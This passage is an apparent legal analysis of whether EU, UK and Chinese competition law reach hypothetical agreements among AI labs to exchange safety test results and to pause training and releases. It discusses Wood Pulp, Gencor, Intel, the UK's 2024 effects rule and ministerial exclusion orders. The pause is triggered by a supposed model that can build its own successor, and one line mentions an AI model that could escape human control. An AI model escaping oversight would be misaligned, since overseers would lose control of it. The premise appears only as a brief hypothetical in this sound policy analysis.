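The case is easy when labs sell in Europe on terms they have agreed with each other. If the four labs set a common price for access to their models, or all promised to cap what a customer could do with them, they would carry out the agreement in Germany whenever they sold a subscription there on those terms. The same would be true if they agreed to sell a new model only with certain abilities switched off. A safety motive might help the labs justify the restriction, but it would not change where they had carried it out.

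Agreement A contains no such terms, and the labs would exchange their results and reports between offices in the United States. The Commission considered a similar point in the pulp case, where KEA's members had exchanged price information. *Extraterritoriality II*, a chapter of an American casebook, reprints what the Commission told the Court. The Commission saw the exchange mainly as support for the price coordination, which the members had carried out in Europe. It accepted that the exchange, if treated as a separate infringement, could be presumed to have taken place in the United States, although with effects in the Community.

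So if Agreement A is only what it appears to be, the implementation test gives the Commission little basis for jurisdiction. A lab may well use a rival's test result to repair a model it sells in Europe, but it makes that decision on its own. The Commission would have a stronger basis if the labs used the exchange to agree on which models to offer European customers, because the exchange would then support a restriction carried out in the EU.

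Agreement B is a harder case because it mainly requires its parties not to do something. The Court in *Wood Pulp* relied on sales and did not have to decide whether not selling can also count as implementation.

### Whether withholding a model is implementation

The first argument for saying yes is the Court's own concern about evasion. If only sales counted, the law would catch foreign rivals that agreed to overcharge Europeans but not those that agreed to supply them with nothing. That would be odd, because the article lists limits on production and technical development alongside price fixing. The Commission's 1988 submission, which *Extraterritoriality II* also reprints, supports the same answer. In it, the Commission argued that jurisdiction depends on where the conduct that the agreement is meant to influence takes place. Agreement B is meant to influence what a lab offers its European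 customers, which is conduct in Europe.

Later cases give this view some support. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 July 1994*, on a cartel in cartonboard for packaging, counted concerted control of supply in the Community as part of the infringement. In 2016 the Court upheld a fine on Toshiba for a gentlemen's agreement under which Japanese makers of power transformers stayed out of Europe and European makers stayed out of Japan. But in both cases some cartel members were selling in Europe under the cartel's protection. The cartonboard producers controlled supply to sustain their price increases, and the European transformer makers served the market that the Japanese had left to them. Neither case involved a product that every party withheld from everyone.

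The opposing argument is that an omission has no obvious location. When a lab halts a training run in a Texas data centre, the only result in Europe is that a model is not released there. If that counts as implementation, the labs implement Agreement B in every country where they would have sold the model, and the implementation test becomes an effects test. It would be wider than the test Darmon proposed, which limited the effects that count. It would also be hard to call the rule territorial, as the Court did, if it covered conduct that took place entirely outside the territory.

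The pulp case involved production cuts, a close parallel to a halted training run. The European Commission had a 1975 note recording that the Scandinavian producers preferred to cut production rather than lower their prices, and a summary of a 1977 meeting in Zurich that mentioned "curtailments and other sacrifices" that were helping steady the market. But the Commission based its jurisdiction on coordinated prices, exchanges of price information and clauses against export or resale, all of which concerned pulp sold to European buyers. It did not claim that idling a mill in Sweden was itself conduct in the Community, and the Court never ruled on the point.

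Agreement B bans both releases and training. Suppose one lab has a finished model ready for its European customers when a rival's test triggers the pause. The lab keeps dealing with those customers but, because of the agreement, does not offer them the new model. That is reasonably close to implementation in Europe, and the Commission would have a good chance of persuading the Court. The training ban looks much more like the idle mill. A cautious lab should assume that the Commission would build its case on the release ban and treat the halted training as part of the same plan.

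Timing may matter more than either argument. Agreement B can have an unlawful object from the day the labs sign it, but until an evaluator reports the dangerous capability, no lab has withheld a model or stopped a training run under it. The place of implementation is decisive under *Wood Pulp*, and a pause that has not been triggered has not been implemented anywhere. To act before the trigger, the Commission would have to rely on the qualified-effects test.

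## Intel: agreements made abroad with effects in Europe

Under the qualified-effects test, the European Commission can apply EU competition law to conduct that took place entirely abroad if it was foreseeable that the conduct would have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. An EU court first used such a test in 1999, to review a merger of South African platinum businesses. In 2017 the European Court of Justice accepted the test in a case about the chip maker Intel, which had made deals with a Chinese computer maker over chips for delivery in China. For AI labs, the test matters most where it is doubtful that they have implemented an agreement in the EU, such as when they halt research in Texas or agree to a pause that has not yet been triggered.

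### Gencor and the platinum merger

In 1995 Gencor, a South African mining group, and Lonrho, a British one, agreed to combine their platinum businesses, which mined and refined the metal in South Africa. The South African competition authority had no objection. The European Commission prohibited the merger in 1996 because it expected the combined business and the market leader, Amplats, to jointly dominate the world market for platinum and rhodium.

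In *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), Gencor argued that the EU's merger rules did not cover economic activity in South Africa. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, ranks below the European Court of Justice. It rejected Gencor's argument, finding that the rules applied because both merging companies had large enough sales in the Community. It also held that international law allowed the EU to apply the rules if the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community.

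Immediacy was difficult to establish because the Commission itself expected the dominance to arise only in the "medium term", once Russia had run down its stocks of the metals. The court answered that the merger would immediately and lastingly change the structure of the market by creating conditions in which abuse was possible and economically rational. The effect was therefore immediate even if the abuse came years later or never happened.

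Gencor also argued that it and Lonrho sold too little in Europe for the merger to have a substantial effect there. The court disagreed, noting that western Europe accounted for 20 per cent of world demand. It also counted the European sales of Amplats, which was not a party to the merger but would share the resulting dominance. The court considered it irrelevant that the merger might affect other parts of the world just as much. It found with little argument that the effect on Europe was foreseeable, since Europe was part of the world market that the merged company and Amplats would dominate.

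As in *Wood Pulp*, the court saw no conflict with the foreign government's position, because South Africa had allowed the merger without requiring it. Ryngaert (2015), in Unijuris' *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities*, finds this too narrow, since the EU's decision plainly limited South Africa's ability to set its own economic policy. But Ryngaert also points out that an effects test can restrain a regulator. Without one, the EU could have claimed jurisdiction over any foreign merger between companies with enough turnover, however small its effect in Europe.

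*Gencor* left open whether the effects test also applied to cartels and other anticompetitive conduct, and *Intel* later settled the question. Before *Intel*, Ryngaert thought the courts might keep the implementation test for cartels and use the effects test only for mergers.

### Intel's deals with Lenovo

In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion under Article 102 for abusing its dominant position in x86 processors, a type of chip that can run Windows computers. It found that Intel had tried to exclude its competitor AMD by giving computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or almost all of their x86 processors from Intel, and by paying some of them to delay, cancel or restrict products with AMD chips.

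Intel's deals with the Chinese company Lenovo had the weakest link with Europe. Advocate General Nils Wahl described them in his 2016 opinion in the case (available free on BAILII). In 2006 Intel offered Lenovo a financial incentive to postpone, and finally cancel, the worldwide launch of two notebooks with AMD chips. In 2007 it offered rebates if Lenovo bought its notebook processors only from Intel. Intel made and sold the chips outside the EU, and Lenovo put them into computers in China.

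Lenovo did sell notebooks in Europe, however. For the last quarter of 2006, it had projected sales of 5,400 units of one postponed model and 4,250 of the other across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Nobody had established how many of these 9,650 computers would have gone to Europe.

Intel argued that implementation was the only valid test and that it had implemented nothing in Europe, where it sold Lenovo no chips. Even if effects counted, Intel said, any effect on Europe was not immediate, because it depended on what an unrelated company did with its own computers, and not substantial, because few computers were involved. Intel also warned that several authorities might claim jurisdiction over the same conduct and punish it more than once.

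### Immediate, substantial and foreseeable

In *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the European Court of Justice rejected Intel's entire challenge to jurisdiction. It reasoned that the effects test has the same purpose as the implementation test, which is to stop firms from escaping EU law by making arrangements abroad that will harm competition in Europe.

An effect is foreseeable if it is probable, so the Commission does not have to wait for the harm or prove that it happened. In Intel's case, it was enough that Lenovo had planned to sell the postponed notebooks in a region that includes the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) as a very important part. Intel suggested that all the notebooks might have been meant for other parts of the region, but the judges treated this as speculation.

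The Court of Justice did not define "immediate", but it found the effect immediate because the Lenovo deals were part of a strategy to keep every Lenovo notebook with an AMD chip off the market, including in Europe. Together with *Gencor*, this suggests that "immediate" is more about directness than speed. An effect can be direct even if it takes time to appear, as with the platinum merger, or if the contract concerns chips delivered on another continent.

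An effect must also be substantial. Only a few thousand notebooks were at issue, but the judges held that the Commission could assess Intel's conduct as a whole. The Lenovo deals were part of a strategy to shut AMD out of the most important sales channels, which Intel did not dispute on appeal, so the effects of the entire strategy counted.

The test does not require intent, although Intel plainly had it. Under *Alcoa*, the labs could argue in their defence that they never intended to affect customers abroad, but that would not help them in the EU if the effect on those customers was foreseeable.

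The Court did not separately answer Intel's warning about overlapping claims of jurisdiction. A worldwide pause would raise this problem, since customers in dozens of countries would lose the same models at the same time. Wahl urged restraint because, by his count, more than 100 authorities claim jurisdiction over anticompetitive practices.

### How the test relates to implementation

The Commission can establish jurisdiction by proving either that firms implemented an agreement in the EU or that the agreement has qualified effects there. *Intel* concerned abuse of dominance, but the Court of Justice discussed Articles 101 and 102 together, so the effects test probably also covers agreements between rivals.

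The effects test covers promises not to do something, which the implementation test in *Wood Pulp* misses. Wahl thought implementation requires an essential part of the unlawful conduct to take place in the EU. If that were the only test, he wrote, EU law would miss unlawful omissions such as boycotts and refusals to deal.

Wahl's opinion would also help the Commission argue that withholding a model *is* implementation. The General Court had said that Intel's abuse was implemented in Europe partly because Lenovo refrained from selling a computer there. Wahl disagreed, because the case was about Intel's own conduct and Lenovo was only its customer. But he said that if the Commission had accused both companies of an unlawful agreement under Article 101, it would have been right to ask whether either party was meant to implement it in Europe. All four labs are parties to Agreement B, so each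 would be withholding its own model from its own customers. The Court of Justice did not rule on the point, because the General Court had considered implementation only for completeness.

### Judging a strategy as a whole

The fine was later annulled, but not on jurisdictional grounds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025), the General Court annulled much of the 2009 decision in 2022 because the Commission had not sufficiently established some of the conduct. The Commission then set a new fine of €376 million for the payments alone, which the General Court reduced to €237 million in December 2025. In March 2026, Crofts reported in *Intel antitrust saga to continue as company appeals again* that Intel had appealed but the Commission had not.

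The most controversial part of the 2017 judgment is the rule that courts assess a company's conduct as a whole when deciding whether EU law applies to it. Wahl had advised against this. The General Court had treated Intel's acts as a "single and continuous infringement", a concept that exists to make proof easier for competition authorities. In his view, the concept could not also widen what the law prohibits. Two foreign deals that might each have fallen outside EU law came within it only because the General Court had grouped them with conduct in Europe.

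Wahl would have asked whether each deal could make Intel's competitors less able to compete in Europe. He doubted that a few thousand computers over a short period could have a substantial effect. He also thought the General Court was wrong to make Intel prove that the notebooks were not bound for Europe, because the Commission must prove its own jurisdiction.

The Court of Justice replied that assessing each practice separately would artificially split a comprehensive strategy into parts that might each escape EU jurisdiction. *EU Competition law and extraterritorial jurisdiction* (Zelger, 2020) examines the criticism that the judges grouped different sets of conduct together, but concludes that their reasoning seems sound.

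Wahl himself provides some of the best support for the reply. He accepted that the Lenovo deals might have weakened AMD's capacity to develop and make chips for the whole world. If Intel could drive out its only viable competitor, it would benefit in Europe wherever the lost customers were. He objected that the General Court had never investigated this. That objection seems right. An authority should be able to assess the parts of a plan together, but it should have to explain how the foreign part contributes to the harm in Europe, and the judgment requires too little explanation.

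Later events gave the critics a better example. After the 2022 annulment, only three of the eight courses of conduct in the original decision remained. In the General Court's *Intel Corporation Inc. v European Commission* (2025), Intel argued that the Commission now had to establish its jurisdiction again over the payments to Lenovo and to Acer, another computer maker, because the sales involved were modest. The General Court refused to reopen the matter because the finding on those payments had become final. Intel had also withdrawn its jurisdiction arguments at an earlier stage. The small foreign deals therefore stayed in the case after most of the other conduct had been removed. But because the General Court relied on finality, the ruling does not show that those payments would have met the test if the Commission had pursued them alone.

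*Extraterritorial Jurisdiction, Antitrust, and the EU Intel Case* (2019) examines whether it should matter that conduct is wholly offshore and affects the territory only through its effects on the world market. Halting a training run abroad fits this description reasonably well.

The rule would also make it hard for labs to reduce their legal risk by splitting a pause into several contracts, such as one for each pair of labs, or one for training and another for releases. If the Commission could prove a common plan, it could assess the effects of all the contracts together.

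### Agreement B during a pause

To see how the elements apply, suppose that 20 million people and businesses in the EU pay for advanced AI models, and that the four labs together serve 80 per cent of them, or 16 million. One lab has a finished model due for release next month, and the others plan to release theirs within the two months after that. An evaluator then reports that one lab's model can build its own successor, and the pause lasts the full six months. A quarter of the labs' EU customers, 4 million, would otherwise have moved to the new models during that time.

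The effect on European customers is foreseeable, since the labs know they have millions of them and have agreed to withhold the models everywhere. It is also immediate, because the lab with the finished model would have offered it directly to those customers within weeks, with no independent company like Lenovo in between. The 4 million customers are more than 400 times the 9,650 notebooks in Lenovo's projections. Customers and notebooks are different units, but on these figures the Commission would not need to rely on a wider strategy to show that the effect is substantial.

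The result could be different for four small labs with 2 per cent of the same market, or 400,000 customers. If their pause delayed a minor update by one month, and 20,000 customers would have used that update, the labs could seriously argue that the effect was insubstantial. The judges in *Intel* set no threshold, so labs cannot calculate in advance exactly how small an effect must be to count as insubstantial.

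### Whether delayed research has an immediate effect

The ban on training is harder to assess. A training run that the labs stop in March might have produced a commercial model in December, or it might have failed. The labs would argue that an effect is not immediate if it depends on nine months of uncertain work.

The Commission has a good answer in *Gencor*, where the platinum merger had an immediate effect even though dominance would come only in the medium term. By analogy, Agreement B changes competition on the day the pause begins. Until then, each lab has to keep improving its models or risk losing customers to the others. During the pause, the labs can stop improving them without that risk, and European customers lose the benefit of the rivalry even if they notice nothing until December.

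The analogy has limits. The court in *Gencor* stressed that the merger would make a lasting change to the market's structure, whereas the pause ends within six months and leaves four independent labs. The labs would also point out that a merger removes a competitor whatever happens later, while a halted experiment may never have led to a product.

The answer probably depends on how close the research is to a product. A lab that stops the final training of its next commercial model directly delays something that European customers would have bought. If it stops exploratory work that might lead to a product in five years, the effect in Europe looks more like the remote or purely hypothetical effects that Wahl wanted to exclude. But the labs may not get to argue this point separately, because Agreement B bans both training and releases, and the Commission could assess the contract as a whole.

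### When other developers can supply

Labs might also argue that the effect is not substantial because European customers could go elsewhere. In the example, other developers already have 20 per cent of the market, and Agreement B does not stop them from releasing better models. Some of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models.

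How much this helps the labs depends on whether the gap is shorter than the pause. Suppose the pause lasts six months, and the best open-weight model starts three months behind and keeps improving at the usual rate. After three months it matches the models the labs are still selling, and by the end of the pause it is three months ahead of them. Without the pause, the best closed model would by then have been six months ahead of those same models, so customers who can switch end up three months behind where they would have been.

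If the gap is seven months instead, the open-weight model does not catch up during the pause, and customers end the pause a full six months behind. Both calculations favor the labs, because open-weight developers may progress more slowly without newer closed models to learn from. Some customers also can't switch easily, for example because they have built their software around one lab's model.

Even with the three-month gap, a court would probably find a substantial effect, because labs with 80 per cent of the market would have stopped competing with one another on new models and millions of customers would have worse products than they would without the agreement. The labs could make better use of outside supply when arguing the merits, because one condition for an exemption is that substantial competition remains.

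But relying on open-weight competitors could weaken the labs' safety case. If a competitor can release an equally dangerous model three months into the pause, the pause does little to delay the danger. The labs would have to argue both that customers have good alternatives and that stopping only their own models makes the world safer. Both claims can be true if the alternatives are useful to customers but lack the dangerous capability, though this becomes harder to argue as open-weight models catch up.

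### Before the pause is triggered

If Agreement B went unused for its two years, the Commission would have to show that the signed promise itself had a foreseeable, immediate and substantial effect. Probable effects are enough, so the Commission's case would depend heavily on how likely the trigger is.

If the labs' own forecasts put the chance of a trigger within two years at 60 per cent, a pause is probable in the ordinary sense. At 5 per cent, the labs could reasonably call the effect hypothetical. The Commission might reply that a 5 per cent chance of delaying new models for 4 million customers is equivalent, on average, to a certain delay for 200,000. The *Intel* judgment doesn't say whether the size of an effect can make up for its low probability.

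Public warnings like Amodei's would make a low estimate harder to defend. A lab that has warned governments that recursive self-improvement may be close can't easily argue to the Commission that a pause triggered by such self-improvement was unforeseeable.

The Commission could also look for effects that begin when the labs sign. If a lab knows that a rival's test result could require it to stop work, it might order fewer chips or cancel a planned training run. Evidence of such decisions would make an early case much stronger. But the agreement could also lead labs to hurry to release models before anyone reached the trigger. Without evidence of what the labs did, the Commission would have an arguable case but could not be confident of winning it.

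### Agreement A

Agreement A easily has effects in Europe, because a lab that learns of a dangerous flaw from a competitor may within days repair the model it sells there. But *Intel* requires a probable effect on competition, and making a model safer does not restrict competition. If the labs keep to the terms, the Commission would struggle to show a qualified effect, even though the labs have 16 million customers in the EU.

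The position changes if the labs can learn from the exchange when their rivals will be ready. Suppose one lab's results show that its next model has serious problems and can't be released for months. The other three no longer need to hurry, and each delays its own release by a month. If their customers make up 12 million of the 16 million, and a quarter of those would have used the new models at once, 3 million people and businesses wait a month longer. That effect could well be substantial. Whether it was foreseeable would depend on how much the reports revealed about unreleased models. The labs could therefore reduce the risk by sharing results only after release, or by sending them through an independent body that removes commercial details. They might not be able to delay a warning about an immediate danger long enough to do either.

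Labs that sign both agreements run a further risk that the Commission will treat the two as one strategy if the results exchanged under Agreement A help the labs decide when to pause or check that nobody is cheating. EU law would then cover the exchange as well as the pause, even if the exchange alone would have fallen outside it. Separate contracts would not be enough to avoid this, so the labs would do better to keep the agreements separate in substance, with different staff and no use of shared results to enforce the pause.

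## The United Kingdom's 2024 change to the reach of its cartel law

Since January 2025, UK competition law has contained both of the tests that the EU courts developed for agreements made abroad. The Chapter I prohibition applies if firms carry out an agreement in the UK or intend to, or if the agreement is likely to have qualified effects on UK trade. Parliament put both tests in a statute whose wording differs from the EU case law in ways that could matter to AI labs. It also matters that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

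### The rule before 2025

The *Competition Act 1998* originally covered only agreements that firms had implemented in the UK or intended to implement there. The Court of Appeal explained in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024) that Parliament had deliberately written the *Wood Pulp* test into the Act. The government had announced that choice in a consultation paper in March 1996.

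The reference to intention makes it easier for the CMA to apply the prohibition to an agreed pause that nobody has triggered. The Court of Appeal gave the example of a cartel among firms in the United States, Canada and Japan with no presence in the UK. The prohibition would cover the cartel if its members intended to implement it in the UK, even if they had not yet done so. Under *Wood Pulp*, by contrast, jurisdiction depends on where an agreement is implemented, and an untriggered pause has not been implemented anywhere.

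The CMA could therefore argue that labs which sign Agreement B already intend to withhold models from British customers if the evaluator reports the dangerous capability. The labs would reply that they hope this never happens, and that a plan for an unlikely event is not an intention. The CMA seems to have the better argument, since the promise would be worthless if the labs did not intend to keep it. But the judges' example had no such condition, and both sides in that case agreed that the prohibition could apply to conduct abroad.

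### The effects rule

Section 119 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* rewrote the prohibition, which covers only agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the UK. An agreement of this kind that firms implement, or intend to implement, in the UK is covered if it may affect UK trade. Any other is covered only if it is likely to have "an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK.

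SCL's *Digital markets and competition law sections of DMCC Act in force* (2024) reports that regulations brought most of the Act's competition sections into force on 1 January 2025. The new rule does not apply to agreements made before then. For example, the safety commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 fall only under the old implementation rule.

The minister responsible, Paul Scully, described the change to a House of Commons committee in June 2023 but said little about the reasons for it. The opposition's Alex Davies-Jones gave a fuller justification, welcoming the change because digital markets are global and saying it would protect UK trade, businesses and consumers wherever the anticompetitive conduct took place (TheyWorkForYou, *Clauses 116*, 2023).

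The new rule closely resembles the EU's:

| | EU test after *Intel* | UK effects rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Probable effects are enough | The effect must be "likely" |
| Immediate | Directness seems to matter more than speed | Same word, undefined |
| Substantial | No fixed threshold, and the Commission may assess a whole strategy together | Same word, undefined, with nothing on grouping conduct together |
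| Foreseeable | Satisfied if the effect is probable | Same word, but in addition to "likely" |
| Effect on what | Competition in the EU | Trade within the UK, with a separate requirement that the agreement restrict competition there |
| Relation to implementation | An alternative basis for jurisdiction | Applies only if the parties neither implement the agreement in the UK nor intend to |

Section 60A of the Competition Act generally requires UK courts and the CMA to avoid inconsistency with EU competition rulings from before 2021, but lets them depart from those rulings for certain reasons. The 2017 *Intel* judgment should therefore guide them on the wording that the UK and EU tests share, and probably on whether to assess a strategy as a whole.

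The word "likely" could help the labs. If they put the chance of a trigger at 5 per cent, the European Commission might still argue that a very large effect makes up for its low probability. The CMA would find that argument harder to make, because the UK statute requires a likely effect. It would do better to rely on the labs' intention to implement the pause, because the agreement then only has to be one that *may* affect trade.

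"Trade" may also be broader than "competition". If Agreement A led a lab to fix a dangerous flaw, more British companies might buy its model. That would affect trade without harming competition. But it would not make the exchange unlawful, because the CMA would still have to show that the exchange restricted competition.

The smaller size of the British market probably makes little difference to whether an effect is substantial. Suppose the UK has 3 million paying users of advanced models, and the four labs serve 80 per cent of them, or 2.4 million. If a quarter of those would have moved to new models during a six-month pause, the pause affects 600,000 customers, or a fifth of the market. The 4 million customers affected in the EU example are also a fifth of their market.

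Even without the change, the CMA has a good argument that labs which agree to withhold finished models from British customers are implementing the agreement in the UK. The new rule adds most where that argument is weakest, such as when labs with no researchers in Britain halt training abroad. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review calls the change "a paradigm shift", which seems too strong for labs with British customers.

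There seems to be no published decision or CMA guidance applying the effects rule to a particular agreement yet. The rule covers only agreements made since the start of 2025, and cartel cases can take years. Labs would have to rely on the rule's wording and on *Intel*.

### Labs with staff in London

Suppose Google is one of the four labs. When the evaluator's report triggers Agreement B, DeepMind's researchers in London have to stop developing more capable models. The training ban was hard to fit under the EU implementation test because halting a run in Texas resembles idling a pulp mill in Sweden. The UK case is different because the researchers in London are carrying out the agreement by stopping work, even if the computers are in Texas.

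The other three labs could not easily escape the Act by arguing that only Google had stopped anything in Britain. The Act requires the parties to implement the agreement in the UK, but does not expressly require each of them to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices, although an office matters only if its staff carry out part of the agreement. A London research team that stopped work would count for much more than a team that talks to ministers.

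The same reasoning may bring Agreement A under UK law. If DeepMind's safety staff send test results from London and receive other labs' results there, part of the exchange takes place in the UK. The CMA would then not need to rely on the effects rule. The exchange would probably still be lawful if the labs kept to the agreement's terms.

Where the labs sign the agreement matters less. Moving the summit in Agreement C from Geneva to London would not alone mean that the labs had implemented the pause in the UK, but it would put some of the witnesses and records within the CMA's reach.

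### Documents held abroad

The CMA may need evidence from San Francisco to prove a case against the labs. Section 26 of the Competition Act lets it require "any person" to produce documents relevant to an investigation. BMW and Volkswagen disputed whether "any person" included foreign companies.

In March 2022 the CMA opened an investigation into carmakers' arrangements for recycling old vehicles. It suspected that they had agreed parts of a cartel abroad and then implemented them in the UK. It demanded documents from the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen and from their German parents. BMW's subsidiary replied that it could not obtain the parent's documents, and the parent refused to hand them over, partly because it feared breaking German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined the parent £30,000, plus £15,000 for each day it failed to comply. Volkswagen challenged the CMA's demand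 in court.

The carmakers initially won, in February 2023. In a joint judgment, the Competition Appeal Tribunal and the High Court called the CMA's reading of its powers "aggressively extraterritorial" and limited section 26 to people and companies with a territorial connection to the UK. On this view, a British subsidiary had to produce only documents it controlled.

In January 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed both parts of that ruling. It reasoned that because Parliament had applied the prohibition to cartels abroad, it must have meant to let the CMA investigate them. Otherwise firms could organise a cartel offshore and largely escape investigation. The court also held that a parent and its subsidiaries can form a single undertaking, so a British subsidiary cannot refuse a demand just because another company in the group controls the documents.

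The carmakers appealed again. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2024) lists both issues, but the court never ruled on them. According to the CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), the companies withdrew their appeals in June 2025, and the CMA cut BMW's penalty for withholding documents to zero as part of a settlement. By then the carmakers had settled the cartel case itself, with fines of more than £77 million. The CMA addressed its decision to companies including Ford and General Motors, so American parents were already within its reach.

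The 2024 Act expressly gave the CMA power to demand documents from abroad, according to the National Law Review. It also replaced the old limits on penalties, which were very small for a frontier lab, with limits based on worldwide turnover.

Two other changes could matter just as much to the labs. When CMA officers search business premises under a warrant, they can now demand electronic information that is accessible from there, even if the company stores it elsewhere. A search of a London office could therefore reach any of the company's internal messages that staff there can access. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also forbids people to destroy or conceal relevant documents if they know or suspect that the CMA is investigating or is likely to, so a lab that expects questions about its talks with rivals can't safely delete its records of them.

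The CMA's powers are still more limited abroad than at home. Its lawyer told the Court of Appeal that a surprise inspection outside the UK was "out of the question", and acknowledged that penalties against foreign companies could be hard to enforce. The judges thought the CMA could take comity into account when deciding whether to use its powers. These limits may do little to protect a lab with a British subsidiary, because the CMA can start with the subsidiary.

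### Two ministerial orders

*Schedule 3 General Exclusions*, part of the Competition Act, lets the Secretary of State exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition by order, without a new Act of Parliament. The Secretary of State can do this to avoid a conflict with one of the UK's international obligations, or for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Either kind of order can cover one agreement or a whole class, and can treat the prohibition as never having applied. That would protect the labs from damages claims under Chapter I as well as from the CMA.

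The first power does not fit Agreement C, although it sounds suited to a summit. The governments only invite and welcome the pledge, so the UK takes on no obligation that could conflict with its competition law. The schedule lets a minister designate certain international arrangements on civil aviation so that they count as obligations, but there is no equivalent for AI. Parliament would hardly have needed the aviation provision if every understanding between governments already counted.

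To use the first power, a minister would need something that binds the UK, such as a treaty in which governments promise to make their frontier developers pause. Even then, critics could say there was no conflict, because the UK could order the pause by law. The minister would have some room to disagree, because the test is whether an exclusion would be "appropriate" to avoid a conflict.

The second power could cover Agreement C as it stands. Ministers have used it fairly often, and not only in wars or disasters. Orders between 2006 and 2008 covered defence work, including warship maintenance and nuclear submarines. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* protected an agreement between the government and the petroleum industry on supplying fuel in an emergency. On 28 March 2020, days after Britain's first pandemic lockdown began, three orders took effect for grocers,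 health services in England and Solent ferry crossings. Orders for health services in Wales and for dairy producers followed in April and May, and a new order for groceries took effect in January 2021.

In November 2021, ministers excluded agreements on football broadcasting rights and on the distribution of carbon dioxide. They made a further order for English health services in 2022. Since ministers found exceptional and compelling reasons to exclude football broadcasting agreements, a minister who believed that an AI model could soon escape human control should be able to find such reasons too.

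The minister would have to be satisfied that those reasons existed. The Act does not say what evidence the minister needs, but a rival developer or consumer group could ask a court to review the decision. A careful minister would want an independent assessment of the danger, an explanation of why separate action by each lab would not be enough, and terms no wider than the danger required. The fact that governments welcomed the pause at the summit might help show that it served a public purpose, but the order would still be needed.

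The 2012 fuel order is a useful model for a pause that may never happen. Its article on *Exclusion from the Chapter I prohibition* protects a standing protocol and further agreements that carry out the protocol while it is active. An AI order could cover the pledge from the start, but protect the labs' detailed arrangements only after the evaluator reported the dangerous capability. If the labs had to act before a minister could respond, the government could backdate the protection. *The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* did this for some agreements between distributors, provided they notified the minister.

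For Agreement A, the government could instead create a block exemption, which exempts a whole category of agreements. Under the *Competition Act 1998*, the CMA would first have to conclude that such agreements were likely to meet the ordinary conditions for exemption, then consult on its proposal. Sharing safety results is much more likely to meet those conditions than a joint halt to development.

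Labs can ask for any of these measures but have no right to them. The UK's separate ban on abusing a dominant position would still apply after an exclusion from Chapter I, unless the minister granted an exclusion from that ban too.

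## China: the car-carrier shipping cartel and the effects rule

China's effects rule is worded more broadly than the EU's or the UK's, but American labs sell so little in mainland China that a pause might not restrict competition there. Chinese authorities have punished foreign cartels, including one among shipping lines that carried cars, but those lines served customers in China.

### The wording of Article 2

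Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) applies the law to monopolistic practices inside China and to practices abroad "which eliminate or restrict competition in the domestic market of China".

Article 2 omits the words that limit the EU and UK effects tests: "immediate", "substantial", "foreseeable" and, in the UK, "likely". It also does not mention intent, which the *Alcoa* judges required. Read literally, it covers a foreign agreement that only slightly weakens competition in China.

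The one real limit in the text is that the agreement must restrict competition in China's own market. The labs might find a second in the wording. Article 3 covers mergers that have "or may have" an anticompetitive effect, whereas Article 2 covers foreign practices that "eliminate or restrict" competition. The labs could argue that a probable effect, which was enough in *Intel*, is not enough in China, so an untriggered pause falls outside the law. SAMR could reply that Article 56 allows fines for agreements that nobody has carried out. But that article doesn't say whether it covers agreements made abroad, so the question seems open.

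The Chinese practitioners Qian, Yang and Chu (2025) restate the rule in *Cartels 2025* without adding conditions. They add that a foreign authority's handling of a case does not necessarily affect whether the Chinese authorities investigate, although comity probably has some influence. An American waiver would presumably have no greater effect on that decision. China expects more restraint from other countries. Under its blocking rules, as the law firm CMS explains, it considers whether a foreign state has a "sufficient nexus" with the conduct that state regulates.

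SAMR also wants to apply China's unfair-competition law abroad. *Circular on Further Thoroughly Implementing the PRC Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (Mok, 2026) describes a March 2026 instruction to explore using it against foreign conduct such as false publicity and theft of trade secrets. The law would not normally cover a pause, but the instruction suggests that SAMR's ambitions abroad are growing.

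### The ban on restricting new technology

Article 17 prohibits agreements among competitors that restrict "the development of new technologies or products", which describes Agreement B almost exactly. It also prohibits limits on output or sales, which would fit the ban on releasing finished models.

The labs would have a better chance of contesting this in court than at SAMR. According to Legal 500's *Cartels* (2024), Chinese courts, unlike the authorities, tend to examine case by case whether a cartel actually restricts competition.

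The public-interest exemption in Article 20, whose examples include environmental protection and disaster relief, is the most promising one for a pause. The labs would have to prove that the agreement serves that purpose, benefits consumers and does not substantially restrict competition in the relevant market. The word "substantially" does therefore appear in Chinese law, but the burden of proof is on the parties rather than SAMR. Labs with very few Chinese customers might quite easily show that the restriction is not substantial. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also add exemptions by regulation, much as a British minister can exclude an agreement by order.

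### The car-carrier cartel

In December 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which then enforced the law's rules on price cartels, announced penalties against eight foreign shipping lines. Four were Japanese, two Chilean, one South Korean and one Swedish-Norwegian. They ran roll-on, roll-off ships, which carry cars, trucks and other wheeled cargo.

Kirkland & Ellis' *China's National Development and Reform Commission Signals Three Major Trends* (2016) describes how the cartel worked. The lines often discussed, in pairs or larger groups, what they would bid and quote. They exchanged sensitive information, agreed prices, and divided customers and routes. If a customer belonged to one line, the others bid too high or did not bid. The NDRC called these agreements "mutual non-aggression", according to Xinhua's *China fines shipping companies for price fixing* (2015).

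The cartel had a strong link to China. Daily Sabah (2015) reported that the collusion lasted more than four years and covered routes between China and Europe, North America and Latin America. The Chinese authorities emphasised the harm to consumers who imported cars and to manufacturers who exported them. Wherever the lines made their agreements, they carried them out by selling transport to and from Chinese ports. These facts would probably have satisfied the implementation test in *Wood Pulp*, so the case shows little about how far Article 2 extends when the parties sell nothing in China.

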